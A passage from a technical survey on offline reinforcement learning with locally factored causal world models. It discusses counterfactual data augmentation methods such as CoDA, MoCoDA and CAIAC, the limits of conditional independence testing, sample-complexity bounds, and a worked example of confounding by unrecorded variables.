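| Record 3 | 72 → 77 | 5 | 30 → 30 | 42 |
| A from record 1, B from record 2 | 20 → 25 | 5 | 95 → 95 | 75 |
| A from record 3, B from record 1 | 72 → 77 | 5 | 80 → 75 | 8 |

The fourth row is a valid transition that is missing from the recorded data. The fifth is invalid because the pucks would have passed through each other. CoDA applies the mask to the new state and action, and rejects this swap because the pucks start within 10 centimetres of each other. The reward may depend on both pucks, so it must be recomputed.

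With n suitable records and m independent parts, there are up to nᵐ combinations, or a million for two pucks and 1,000 records. The combinations give a policy-learning algorithm joint states that are missing from the log, but they add no information about how either puck slides.

Each part must also follow the same rule in both records. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one icy. The floor never varies within a room, so movement there seems independent of it. Swapping the floors between records would create a false record in which an object on ice moves as if the floor were dry.

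CoDA was tested offline on a simulated game of Pong whose three parts are two paddles and a ball. The same learning algorithm was trained on the recorded data alone, on that data plus an equal amount generated by an ensemble of plain models, or on that data plus an equal amount generated by swaps. The table shows average success in per cent.

| Recorded transitions | Recorded data only | With plain-model data | With swaps |
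|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 |

CoDA had to learn its mask here, from the attention weights of a transformer trained to predict the next state. Attention weights control how much each part of the input contributes to each output. When the researchers used the same transformer to generate transitions, the success rate fell to 12.2 per cent with 25,000 records and 44.2 per cent with 250,000, below the results with recorded data alone. Its attention weights were still good enough to find parts that could be swapped, even though its predictions were too inaccurate to simulate the game.

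### Generating combinations when parts overlap

Swaps work only if the parts are completely separate. If a robot uses one hook to sweep two boxes, the hook and the action can influence both boxes, so no part can be swapped on its own. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction by replacing the recorded parts with learned models.

MoCoDA first fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the recorded values of each set of parents. In the hook example, one set contains the hook, the action and box 1, and the other contains the hook, the action and box 2. To create a new state and action, MoCoDA draws the hook, action and box 1 from one mixture, then draws box 2 from the other, given the hook and action already drawn. Each set of parents resembles something in the log, but the combination of box positions can be new.

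A masked dynamics model then predicts the next state. For each next-state variable, it converts every input into a list of numbers and sets the list to zero if the input has no arrow to that variable in the current region. It then predicts from the sum of the lists, so inputs without an arrow can't affect the prediction. Finally, MoCoDA labels the generated transitions with rewards and trains an ordinary offline algorithm on them and the recorded data.

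### How many records does the model need?

Theorem 1 of the MoCoDA paper assumes m regions of equal size. In each region the transition splits into k mechanisms, each a separate predictor with its own parents, and the learner estimates each mechanism by counting. Suppose that in every region it has at least

n = c k² |cᵢ| log(|S||A|/δ) / ε²

records for every setting of each mechanism's parents, where |cᵢ| is the number of values the mechanism's output can take and c is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the summed absolute error in the next-state probabilities (twice the total variation distance) is at most ε for every state and action. The k² appears because the errors of the k mechanisms add up, so each must be below ε/k, and an error k times smaller takes k² times as much data.

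Corollary 1 converts this into a total number of records:

N = c m k² (|S|²|A| / m²)^(1/k) log(|S||A|/δ) / ε².

A full transition table needs c|S|²|A| log(|S||A|/δ)/ε², so the main change is that |S|²|A| now appears under a k-th root.

Suppose each of k objects has 100 possible states and its own set of 4 actions. Then |S|²|A| = 40,000ᵏ. The table leaves out c, the logarithm and ε, which are the same for every entry in a row.

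| Objects (k) | Full table | One region | 2ᵏ regions | 2^(k²) regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 billion | 160,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 640,000 | 2.6 million | 164 million |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 million | 23 million | 2.4 × 10¹³ |

The last column has one region for every possible graph. Each of the k² possible arrows from the k current objects to the k next ones is either present or absent, so there are 2^(k²) graphs. For six objects that is 69 billion, whereas Pitis and colleagues count only k2ᵏ, or 384. They argue that the saving remains exponential even if m grows exponentially with k, because the base of that growth, 2, is tiny compared with the number of states and actions. That is reasonable for 2ᵏ regions, but 2^(k²) eventually outgrows any fixed base raised to the power k. For six objects, the saving over a full table falls from a factor of about 3 ×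 10²¹ with one region to about 2 × 10¹⁴ with all possible graphs. With seven objects there would be more graphs than joint states, and the formula would stop making sense. A real environment will probably use only a small share of the possible graphs.

Another problem appears in the row for two objects, where the number of regions seems to make no difference. With k = 1, where nothing is factored, the formula gives |S|²|A|/m, but dividing a table into m pieces should not reduce the data it needs. The error comes from assuming that each region leads to only |S|/m of the states. Usually a region can lead to many more, and allowing all of them changes m² in the formula to m. For six objects, this correction raises the last two entries to 46 million and 1.5 × 10¹⁵. The saving is still enormous, but it shrinks faster as the number of regions grows.

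In another respect, the bound is too pessimistic. It includes a factor of m because the learner starts from scratch in every region. But a lone puck slides the same way whatever the other pucks are doing, so a model that shared this knowledge between regions could need far fewer records.

The theorem also has strong conditions. It covers finite tables, while MoCoDA's experiments use neural networks and continuous variables. It assumes the regions and their graphs are known, and its corollary assumes that the records are spread evenly over the parent settings. If the pucks rarely touch in the log, the learner needs more records, as with the rarely differing variables in the last section. When pucks touch, they also form one large joint mechanism, which violates the assumption that every region splits into k mechanisms of the same size. Finally, the theorem bounds only prediction error. Pitis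 and colleagues note that the simulation lemma could turn this into a bound on a policy's value.

### Sparse now, entangled later

Pitis and colleagues explain why a value function trained only on the log may not generalise to unseen combinations of objects, even if the factored model is accurate for them. Suppose puck A is at 20 centimetres, moving right by 5 per step, and puck B is at 80, moving left by 5. The pucks don't influence each other for the next few steps, but they will meet after six. If the reward depends on where A ends up, A's value already depends on B's position and velocity. At γ = 0.95, a reward six steps away still has 74 per cent of its weight.

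The ring of ten variables in the last section showed the same effect. If the log contains few combinations of the objects, the one-step graph doesn't help the value function generalize to the others. MoCoDA therefore uses the factored model to predict single steps from new combinations, where sparsity does help, and trains the value function and policy on those predictions.

This is a hypothesis about typical environments, not a theorem. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that some objects never interact and that value functions sometimes generalise well without help.

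### The model and the training distribution

MoCoDA changes both the dynamics model and the states and actions the policy trains on, and its two offline experiments help separate the effects of these changes. The researchers wrote the masks by hand in both experiments.

In the simpler experiment, an agent moves around a square. The 40,000 recorded transitions run from left to right and from bottom to top in an L-shaped area. In the test, the agent must go from the bottom left to the top right, ideally along the diagonal. Horizontal and vertical movements are independent except in the top right quarter. The table shows each model's mean squared prediction error, multiplied by 100.

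| Model | Recorded distribution | MoCoDA distribution | Random states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.14 | 0.95 | 4.40 |
| One graph everywhere | 0.36 | 0.41 | 3.17 |
| Local graphs | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2.03 |

The plain model has the lowest error only on the recorded distribution. On the MoCoDA distribution, most of the improvement comes from assuming a single sparse graph, even though that graph is wrong in a quarter of the square. The further gain from local graphs is small compared with its variation between runs.

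The policy results for this task compare only training distributions, because the locally factored model produced all the generated data. With TD3-BC, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to its training data, the agent took 40.0 steps on average after training on recorded data, 26.1 after adding transitions from random states and actions, 21.4 with CoDA's swaps, and 21.0 with MoCoDA's distribution. Two other offline algorithms, BCQ and CQL, showed a similar pattern. About three quarters of MoCoDA's improvement therefore required the factored model but no careful choice of states.

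The harder experiment used the robot with the hook. In a million recorded transitions, an expert swept exactly one box to one side of a table. At test time, the robot had to sweep both boxes to the same side. The researchers also generated data with a plain dynamics model and tried a rebalanced distribution that spread the boxes' joint positions more evenly. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

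| Training data | Dynamics model | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | none | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| MoCoDA distribution | plain | 14.0 | 29.3 |
| MoCoDA distribution | locally factored | 20.7 | 38.7 |
| Rebalanced distribution | plain | 15.3 | 26.0 |
| Rebalanced distribution | locally factored | 64.7 | 84.0 |

With TD3-BC, generating new combinations added about 29 points even when the model was plain. The factored model added only 9 more on the ordinary MoCoDA distribution, but 58 on the rebalanced one. The largest gain came from combining the factored model with rebalancing. Rebalancing made no clear difference with the plain model, presumably because it requires predictions further from the logged data, where that model is inaccurate.

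Even the plain-model rows use structural knowledge, because the sampler used the known parent sets in every case. Rebalancing also required knowing that the test would involve placing both boxes. The table has no row for a standard plain method such as MOPO, which would simulate forward from recorded states, so the experiment doesn't show how much MoCoDA gains over ordinary offline planning.

### Learning the local graphs

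A user without a hand-written mask has to learn one. *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) learns the regions, their graphs and the dynamics model together. A network maps each state and action to a list of numbers and rounds it to the nearest of 16 learned codes. Each code stands for one region and produces one graph. Training favours accurate predictions but adds a small penalty for every arrow, which encourages the model to group situations in which the same few arrows are enough. With enough codes, and under assumptions that include faithfulness and a fully recorded state, the grouping with the best expected score recovers the true regions and graphs.

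One of their tests has ten nodes, each with one of five colours. A node's next colour can normally depend on many others, but when the root is red, it is the only one of the node's possible parents that matters. During testing the root is always red, and some other nodes show corrupted colours. With two corrupted nodes, the models predicted the remaining colours with the following accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy (per cent) |
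|---|---|
| Plain | 31 |
| Learned graph for all states | 36 |
| True graph for all states | 34 |
| Separate graph for each situation | 42 |
| Learned regions | 66 |

All five were about 88 to 90 per cent accurate on data like the training data, where random guessing would score 20 per cent. Even the true global graph hardly helps, because it includes arrows that have no effect when the root is red. This strongly supports local graphs, but it isn't an offline result, because the agents collected data throughout training.

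Other methods differ mainly in how they choose the arrows. *SPARTAN* (2024) argues that earlier models fail to find accurate local graphs in complex scenes, and penalises attention between objects in a transformer to correct this. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) also builds its graph from attention, and counts the paths between objects across layers. In *Causal Process Models* (2025), reinforcement learning agents choose the arrows, but the tests cover only one environment, where objects push each other. *Modeling What Changes* (2026) predicts at each step which objects will change, and by how much.

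Planning also requires the graph to be right for actions that weren't taken. For example, a different push might make two pucks collide that stayed apart under the recorded action. *WhatIf* (2026) criticises earlier models, including SPARTAN, for learning local arrows only to predict what happened, and makes the graph depend on the action.

### Offline tests of learned masks

*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) reports that CoDA's attention-based mask worked poorly on larger robot tasks. The transformers reached low prediction error, but in one task their attention weights did not even show that an object's state influences its own next state.

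The method CAIAC learns only which objects the robot can influence at a given moment. It gives a learned model 64 random actions in the same state and measures how much the predictions for each object differ. If the predictions for an object barely differ, CAIAC treats it as out of the robot's control and swaps its recorded motion with that of the same object in another record. CAIAC assumes that objects rarely influence each other, so it would miss one puck hitting another.

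In a simulated kitchen, the demonstrations always began with the objects in the same arrangement, while the tests began with random arrangements. With CAIAC's swaps, an algorithm that learns skills from demonstrations moved the kettle in 81 per cent of trials, against 18 per cent with CoDA's learned mask and 7 per cent without new data. For opening the microwave, the figures were 75, 7 and 1 per cent. Success on the other four tasks was 14 per cent or less, and few or no demonstrations showed those tasks being done from the robot's starting position.

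The kitchen test wasn't purely offline. The actions in the expert demonstrations varied too little, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues added data from random actions to train the influence model. They also chose the threshold for "influence" by checking success on the task. The comparison is fair because the competing masks received the same extra data and tuning, but someone with only a log couldn't collect random actions or test thresholds on the task.

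Their offline reinforcement learning experiments show when the swaps are useful. In one, four cubes always stood in a line in the training data but were scattered in the tests. CAIAC did well, and a method based on a plain dynamics model did poorly. In another, the training data was limited but had no spurious pattern, and the plain-model method beat CAIAC. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that the plain model was accurate enough there to generate useful data, while some of CAIAC's swaps were physically impossible.

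*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes similar swaps, but chooses state variables that have no direct effect on the reward. Such a swap can still be invalid. For example, a car's speed may have no direct effect on the reward, but swapping it would make the recorded next position wrong.

Recent offline work has also recombined experience without learning local graphs. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) generates transitions for unseen combinations of task components, uses offline reinforcement learning to check whether the transitions are useful, and retrains the generator on those that pass. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025), a generative model that imitates recorded behaviour outperforms CQL in states that combine familiar elements in new ways.

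*FaST* (2026) generates transitions in stages, so it can draw several actions for one state and keep the most promising. The paper contrasts this with locally factored methods, which broaden coverage but don't improve the actions. The main baseline was a filter applied to the output of SynthER, which generates each transition as one undivided list of numbers. Across three simulated robots, the filter did better than FaST on one, tied on another and did worse on the third. FaST separates the state from the action but doesn't separate objects from one another, so these results don't test whether local graphs help.

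## Do the guarantees survive when the structure must be learned?

The theorems that show savings in data and coverage assume the learner already knows the parents of each next-state variable. A learner with only logged data has to infer them and can get them wrong. Some guarantees still hold in this case, but they require assumptions about how clearly each parent's effect shows in the data, and the data may have to cover more combinations of inputs.

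### What a log can reveal

Observation alone usually can't show which of two correlated variables influences the other. But in a world model, causal arrows can only run forward in time. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* that observational data alone can therefore identify the whole causal graph.

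This result requires unlimited records and inputs that vary enough. Strong correlation can make it hard to tell which input matters. If brake and wiper agree in 99 per cent of the records, a log of 10,000 has only 100 that can separate their effects. A deterministic relation can make the separation impossible. In the FOCUS toy car, v_x² + v_y² = v², so once v and v_x are fixed, only the sign of v_y can vary. If the car always drives north, the sign is fixed too, and we can't tell from the log whether the next position depends on v_y or on v and v_x.

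Rare events also make causal arrows hard to detect. If two pucks collide in one of every 1,000 records, a test that averages over the whole log measures an effect about 1,000 times smaller than that of a collision.

### Testing for one arrow

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. Suppose the brake and the wipers are each on half the time, and are both on or both off in 99 per cent of the records. The car slows with probability 0.9 when the driver brakes and 0.1 otherwise. It then slows in 89 per cent of the records with the wipers on and 11 per cent of those with the wipers off, so the wipers and the next speed are dependent. But the car slows in 90 per cent of the records with the brake on and 10 per cent of those with the brake off, whether the wipers are on or off, so the wipers and the next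 speed are conditionally independent given the brake.

A conditional independence test returns a p-value, the probability of seeing a dependence at least as strong as the one in the data if the variables were conditionally independent. FOCUS uses a kernel-based test, which handles continuous variables without assuming a particular form of relationship, and draws an arrow when the p-value is below a threshold. Zhu and colleagues describe the p-value as the probability that the two variables are independent, a common misreading. A high p-value can mean that there is no arrow, or that the log has too few informative records for the test to detect one.

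The result also depends on which variables the test holds fixed. FOCUS holds all the other current variables fixed, but none of the other next-step variables. In the car example, if the test didn't hold the current state of the brake fixed, it would add a false arrow from the wipers to speed.

Holding a next-step variable fixed can create a false arrow. Suppose the log has one entry per minute, and rain can start between entries. Among records where the windscreen was wet at one entry and still wet at the next, it was probably raining if the wipers were running, but if they were off, the windscreen may just not have dried. The wiper switch therefore helps predict rain at the next entry within these records, and the test would produce a false arrow from wipers to rain. The windscreen's next wetness is a collider, a common effect of the two variables being tested.

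This problem arises only if next-step variables influence each other or share an unrecorded cause. Otherwise, holding them fixed adds no false arrows to the graph, though it can make real ones harder to detect. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the method recovered much less accurate graphs without the rule.

The rule also reduces the number of tests needed. Wang and colleagues show that one test is enough to decide whether each possible arrow exists, under the conditions given earlier for reading prediction as causation. The simplified car has 18 possible arrows, so it needs 18 tests. Trying every possible set of other current variables for each arrow would take 576 tests.

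### No test works for every distribution

Even with the right variables held fixed, no test of conditional independence between continuous variables is reliable without some restriction on the possible distributions, as Shah and Peters prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). If a test draws a false arrow at most 5 per cent of the time for every continuous distribution, it also finds any real arrow at most 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than drawing arrows at random.

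*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) attributes the difficulty of conditional independence testing to a "blind spot". For every case of real dependence, there is a conditionally independent case that the test can't tell apart from it. For example, if the log records brake pressure to many decimal places, no two records have the same pressure, so an apparent effect of the wipers could be an extremely jagged effect of brake pressure.

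The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that conditional independence can be tested when the variable held fixed is discrete. For continuous variables, *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists assumptions that make testing possible, such as smooth relationships or knowing how one of the tested variables is distributed given those held fixed. If the log stores the data-collecting policy's action probabilities, we know this distribution for actions, but not for state variables.

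Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, studies a weaker requirement, that the rate of false arrows only has to approach the chosen level as the data grow. Any such test still has almost no chance of detecting certain real dependences. But Sutherland also constructs a test that, with enough data, detects every dependence above a chosen strength. A guarantee for a learned graph can therefore cover strong parents more easily than weak ones.

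### A greedy search for parents

In *Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics*, Hallak, Schnitzler and colleagues (2015) prove a bound on policy evaluation that allows for weak parents. Their algorithm, G-SCOPE, uses trajectories collected by one policy to estimate another policy's total reward over T steps. The state has D variables with Γ possible values each, and the learner knows the reward function but not each variable's parents.

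For each next-state variable, G-SCOPE starts with no parents and gives every input a score. It compares the distribution of the variable's next value with and without knowledge of the input, and the score is the largest summed absolute difference between the two. Only combinations of input values and action that appear more than N times in the log count, where

N = (2Γ²/ε²) × ln(2Γ/δ₁).

Here ε is the desired precision and δ₁ is the allowed chance of failure for each estimate. If the highest score is above C₂ + 2ε, where C₂ is a tolerance explained below, G-SCOPE adds the highest-scoring input to the parents and scores the rest again. It stops when no input scores high enough or no combination has enough records. It then estimates the transition probabilities by counting and simulates the new policy.

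In the car example, knowing the brake setting moves the probability of slowing from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, so the brake scores 0.8. The wipers score 0.784, so G-SCOPE should add the brake first. The wipers should then score zero, apart from sampling error.

Hallak and colleagues make three assumptions, which allow some parents to be too weak to detect. The first is that whenever a strong parent is missing, some strong parent affects the prediction more than any non-parent does, by at least C₁. For the car, the margin is only 0.016. Their theorem requires C₁ to be greater than 4ε + C₂, so ε must be below 0.004 even if C₂ is zero. With δ₁ = 0.001, N is then about 4.1 million. If the brake and wipers varied independently, the margin would be 0.8 and N could be about 1,700.

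Hallak and colleagues give an example that violates this assumption. A non-parent predicts a variable's next value exactly, while each of the variable's two parents is only partly informative, so G-SCOPE picks the non-parent first. (The printed scores, 2 and 1, seem to be doubled, but this doesn't affect the order.) A similar case is a lamp that is lit only when two switches are both on. If people rarely touch the switches, the lamp's current state predicts its next state better than either switch alone, but doesn't cause it.

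The choice does no harm in their example, because the non-parent predicts perfectly. They add that with some noise, the non-parent would be less accurate than the two parents together. A change of policy could also make it a bad choice, because the lamp's current state is no longer a good guide to its next one if the new policy flips the switches often.

The second assumption is that once the search has found all the strong parents, no non-parent can change the prediction by more than C₂. If all the parents are strong, C₂ is zero. If some are weak, a non-parent correlated with a parent that the search missed can still change the prediction.

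The third assumption, diminishing returns, is that an input that seems less informative than another doesn't become much more informative once the other is known. This fails for a lamp that is lit when exactly one of two switches is on. If each switch is on half the time, independently of the other, neither helps predict the lamp by itself. The two together determine it, but a search that adds one input at a time never finds them. The theorem's constant C₃ is apparently meant to be the amount by which this assumption may be violated, but the printed inequality has it on the wrong side for that reading.

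### What the theorem guarantees

Under these assumptions, and with enough trajectories, the error in the policy's value is with high probability at most

T² × (δ* + Dε*), where ε* = (4m + 1)ε + mC₂ + m²C₃.

Here m is the largest number of parents of any variable. The term δ* accounts for combinations of parent values that are too rare in the log to estimate. It depends on a coverage ratio for each combination of parent values and action, much like the per-factor coefficient C_f that Uehara and Sun published six years later. The log therefore doesn't need to contain the full states that the new policy visits, even though the learner doesn't know the parents at the start.

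More data can reduce ε, but it doesn't reduce C₂ or C₃. If weak parents make these constants positive, the bound never reaches zero.

The bound is also very loose. For 20 yes-or-no variables with up to four parents each and T = 200, it is at least 13.6 million times ε, while the value can't exceed 200. Even if C₂ and C₃ were zero, reducing the bound to 20 would require more than 60 trillion records of each parent setting.

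In experiments, G-SCOPE needed far less data. Hallak and colleagues, who used decision trees in place of full probability tables, tested it in three environments:

| Environment | State | Trajectories | Steps in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, a small navigation game | 4 variables, 500 states | up to 2,000 | 200 |
| Randomly generated | 20 yes-or-no variables, about a million states | 20 or 200 | 200 |
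| Space Invaders | 1,024 bits of game memory | 40 or 200 | 1,000 |

In Taxi, G-SCOPE had a low error after a few trajectories and performed about as well as a version that knew the true parents. With very few trajectories it did better, because it used simpler predictors. A model with a separate table for every state and action needed many more trajectories. In the random environments, G-SCOPE was slightly worse than the version with known parents. In Space Invaders, where nobody knows the true parents, its error was much lower than those of two methods that reuse recorded trajectories without learning a model. Those two methods did no better than always guessing a value of zero.

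These logs were unusually favourable because the data-collecting policy chose actions at random in all three environments. The actions were unrelated to the current state, unlike those of a driver who uses the wipers when it rains. The experiments also didn't test a plain model with separate predictors, so they don't show how much of the gain came from selecting parents.

### A bound that depends on the number of arrows

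The main theorem of *BECAUSE* bounds the loss of a learned policy. It uses a world model of the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M μ(s′),

where φ is a list of features of the current state and action, and μ is a list of features of the next state. Each non-zero entry in the matrix M is an arrow from a current feature to a next-step feature. The method learns M by regression with a penalty on the number of non-zero entries, written ‖M‖₀.

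Theorem 1 states that, over H steps, the loss relative to the best policy is with high probability at most a constant times

min{ c log(‖M‖₀/ξ) √|S|, c′σ √‖M‖₀ } × Σₕ E[ √( log(1/δ) / n(s_h, a_h) ) ].

|S| is the number of states, σ is the noise level, ξ is an accuracy target, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and c and c′ are constants. The average follows the best policy, and n(s, a) is the number of times the full state s and action a appear together in the log. When the second expression in the braces is smaller, the bound grows with the square root of the number of arrows. Reducing a 20 × 20 matrix from 400 non-zero entries to 25 would then make the bound four times smaller, which would otherwise take 16 times as much data.

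However, this theorem doesn't relax the coverage requirement, because its bound depends on the number of records for each full state-action pair. In the earlier example with a million records, that number is about 244, whereas 62,500 records share the same parent values and action. If the best policy visits a state-action pair that isn't in the log, the bound is infinite, however few arrows the graph has.

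The proof doesn't fully support the theorem either. It derives one error for each expression in the braces, adds the two errors, and then replaces the sum with the smaller error. The sum can be far larger than that, so the proof supports only a bound based on the larger error, which may contain √|S|. For ten yes-or-no variables, √|S| is 32, and for thirty it is about 33,000. If the expression with √|S| is the larger one, removing arrows hardly improves the bound.

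Another step assumes that the values of all states add up to at most 1 in a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. But if 100 states each lead to the goal with certainty, their values alone add up to 100.

The constant c′ also depends on how correlated the inputs are. It is proportional to 1/κ, where κ measures how much the inputs vary separately. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation r, κ is 1 − r. When the brake and wipers are both on or both off in 99 per cent of the records, r is 0.98, so c′ is 50 times as large as for uncorrelated inputs.

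These problems concern the theorem, not the method's experimental results.

### Extra inputs and missing parents

A learned graph can include an input that isn't a parent, or leave out one that is. The table below compares these mistakes for the car, whose brake and wipers again agree in 99 per cent of the records. Each predictor estimates the probability of slowing by counting the records for each setting of its inputs. The entries are approximate root-mean-square errors from new calculations.

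| Inputs | Data like the log, 1,000 records | Data like the log, 100,000 records | Wipers on, brake off, 1,000 records | Wipers on, brake off, 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake (correct) | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Brake and wipers | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Wipers only | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An extra input makes the estimates noisier. The added error is small on data like the log but large when the driver uses the wipers without braking, because only 5 of the first 1,000 records show that combination. More data fixes this, but the predictor with the extra input needs 100 times as many records as the correct one.

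If the learned structure omits a parent, more data doesn't remove the resulting error. When the model uses the wipers as an input instead of the brake, its prediction error is fairly small on data like the log, but under the new policy it is larger than that of a model with no inputs. Omitting even a weak parent can matter, because the simulation lemma allows a small prediction error to become a large error in the policy's value.

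Pessimism also protects better against extra inputs than against missing ones. The predictor with both inputs has few records of wiping without braking, so a penalty based on the number of records would be large for that case. The wipers-only predictor has about 500 records with the wipers on, so its penalty would be small even though its estimate is wrong by 0.79.

This is a reason to include an input when in doubt. Hallak and colleagues set C₂ to zero in practice, which makes G-SCOPE accept more inputs. They do this because a non-parent can carry information about a parent that the search missed. But as the wipers-only row shows, the non-parent is useful only while its correlation with the parent lasts.

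### Learning from several environments

A learner with access to several environments can also find shared causes by comparing them, because a link that appears in one may be absent in another. Mutti and colleagues study a learner that experiments in M environments and must then plan in a new one from the same family. In their simulated example, each environment is a person. Study time affects everyone's academic performance, but caffeine affects only some people's weight. The learner finds the causal graph for each person and keeps only the links that all of them share.

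Suppose there are d state variables with n possible values each, and each has at most Z shared parents. Their Theorem 4.3 states that, over H steps, the loss relative to the best policy is with high probability at most

ε + 2λH³ d n^(2Z+1)

after a number of samples on the order of M H⁶ d³ Z² n^(5Z+3) / ε², ignoring logarithms. Here λ is the largest summed absolute difference between the next-state probabilities of the shared model and those of any environment in the family.

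The λ term works like a missing parent. The shared model leaves out caffeine even for people whose weight it affects, and more data from the training environments can't correct that. With H = 10, ten yes-or-no variables and Z = 2, this term is 640,000λ, while no policy's value can exceed 10. The bound is therefore informative only if λ is below about 0.000016, which requires the environments to be almost identical.

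The learner also has much more control than one with a fixed dataset, because it can set the state and action before each sample. It draws every input uniformly and independently, so the brake and wipers are uncorrelated, and it can test each input against each next-state variable without holding anything else fixed. The number of samples it needs to find every arrow above a given strength in one environment grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. On the rainy-day log, the same test would draw an arrow from the wipers to speed. Mutti and colleagues suggest that similar results can hold offline with suitable coverage, but they don't prove this.

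Their proof also does not account for inputs that matter only in combination. According to one lemma, omitting all arrows too weak to detect changes the predictions by at most dZ times the detection threshold. But the lamp that is lit when exactly one switch is on shows no dependence on either switch by itself, so the learner omits both arrows. The prediction then changes from certainty to 50:50, however low the threshold is. The theorem therefore needs another assumption, such as the diminishing returns in G-SCOPE.

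In a simulation with three training environments, the learned graph became exactly right as the number of samples grew. But the transition model's error levelled off at about 0.05, because the differences between the environments didn't average out as the theory assumes.

### Carrying doubt about the graph into a policy's value

Zhu and colleagues say that the uncertainty in a learned causal structure is hard to quantify. Recent work seems to offer no general bound on how this uncertainty affects a policy's value. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) comes close. It bounds the loss of a policy learned from an uncertain world model if the concentrability coefficient is finite. But its bound covers uncertainty about the world model as a whole, not about which inputs are parents.

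The usual significance threshold limits false arrows, which do less harm than missed parents, so it doesn't fill this gap. A valid test with a threshold of 0.05 draws about one in 20 of the arrows that don't exist, but it can miss any number of real parents. With finite data, no useful limit on missed parents is possible unless real arrows have some minimum strength.

A learner could instead avoid committing to one graph by extending Uehara and Sun's pessimistic method. The following sketch is new. Suppose the learner knows that each of ten yes-or-no variables has two parents, but not which two. For each variable, it fits a predictor for each of the 45 possible pairs and keeps every predictor, whichever pair it uses, that fits the log nearly as well as the best one. It then scores a policy by its lowest value across all combinations of the kept predictors. This search would be at least as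 slow as the original method's.

Choosing among 45 pairs adds little to the statistical error, because it adds only the logarithm of 45, about 4, to a table of 32 entries. It has a larger effect on the coverage needed. The learner may keep a predictor that uses two wrong inputs, and that predictor's error can depend on four variables, the two it uses and the two true parents. The data must therefore cover the combinations of all four with the action. With the same actions, evenly spread data and comparator as in the earlier example, the coefficient rises from 16 to 64. The learner would then need between four and five times as many records as if it knew the parents.

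Correlation can make the difference much larger. In the earlier case where two variables differ in only 1 per cent of the records and no next-state variable has both as parents, the coefficient stays at 16 if the learner knows the parents. If it doesn't, it may keep a predictor that uses the wrong one of the two variables, and the coefficient is 3,200. That coefficient becomes infinite if the two variables never differ in the records, and more data of the same kind would not help.

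## What if the data-collecting policy used information that was not recorded?

The methods for learning parents assume no hidden confounders. If the data-collecting policy responded to an unrecorded cause of what happens next, a world model fitted to the log can be wrong about an action's effect, even with the right recorded inputs and unlimited data.

### A treatment that seems to do harm

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital with the same vital signs. Half look very ill to the doctors and half look fairly well, but nobody records how they look. The doctors treat 90 per cent of those who look ill and 10 per cent of those who look well. In both groups, treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points.

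| How the patient looked | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 450 | 180 (40%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Well | 50 | 45 (90%) | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| All patients | 500 | 225 (45%) | 500 | 375 (75%) |

The hospital's record contains only the last row. A model fitted to it predicts that 45 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 75 per cent without, so a planner would withhold the treatment. In fact, 65 per cent would recover if the doctors treated everyone and 55 per cent if they treated no one.

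Better input selection can't fix this, because the model already uses exactly the recorded parents of recovery, which are vital signs and treatment. Collecting data on more patients reduces the standard error of the 30-point gap, from about 3 points with 1,000 patients to about 0.3 with 100,000, but doesn't remove the bias. A pessimistic method that penalises rarely tried actions doesn't help either, because half the patients received treatment and so neither action is rare.

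In a second hypothetical hospital, the treatment really does lower recovery from 75 to 45 per cent, and the doctors decide whom to treat by tossing a coin. Its record looks the same as the first hospital's. If both hospitals treated everyone, 65 per cent would recover in the first and 45 per cent in the second, so any method that uses only the record is wrong by at least 10 points for one of them. Knowing the parents of speed resolved the ambiguity between the two cars whose wires were swapped, but knowing the recorded parents doesn't help here because they are the same in both hospitals.

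Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove a version of this for decisions over H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They construct two environments that produce identical data, but the value of a new policy differs between them by 2εH, where ε measures how strongly the data-collecting policies depend on the hidden variable. As ε approaches ½, the difference approaches H, the full range of possible values.

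### Adjusting for the missing variable

If the hospital had recorded how each patient looked, u, a learner could use the adjustment formula:

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(u | s) P(s′ | s, a, u).

The notation do(a) means that someone imposes the action regardless of u. For treatment, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.65, which is correct. The record instead gives

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ P(u | s, a) P(s′ | s, a, u),

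or 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.45. Only the weights differ. The adjustment formula uses the share of ill-looking patients among everyone with these vital signs, while the record uses their share among the treated.

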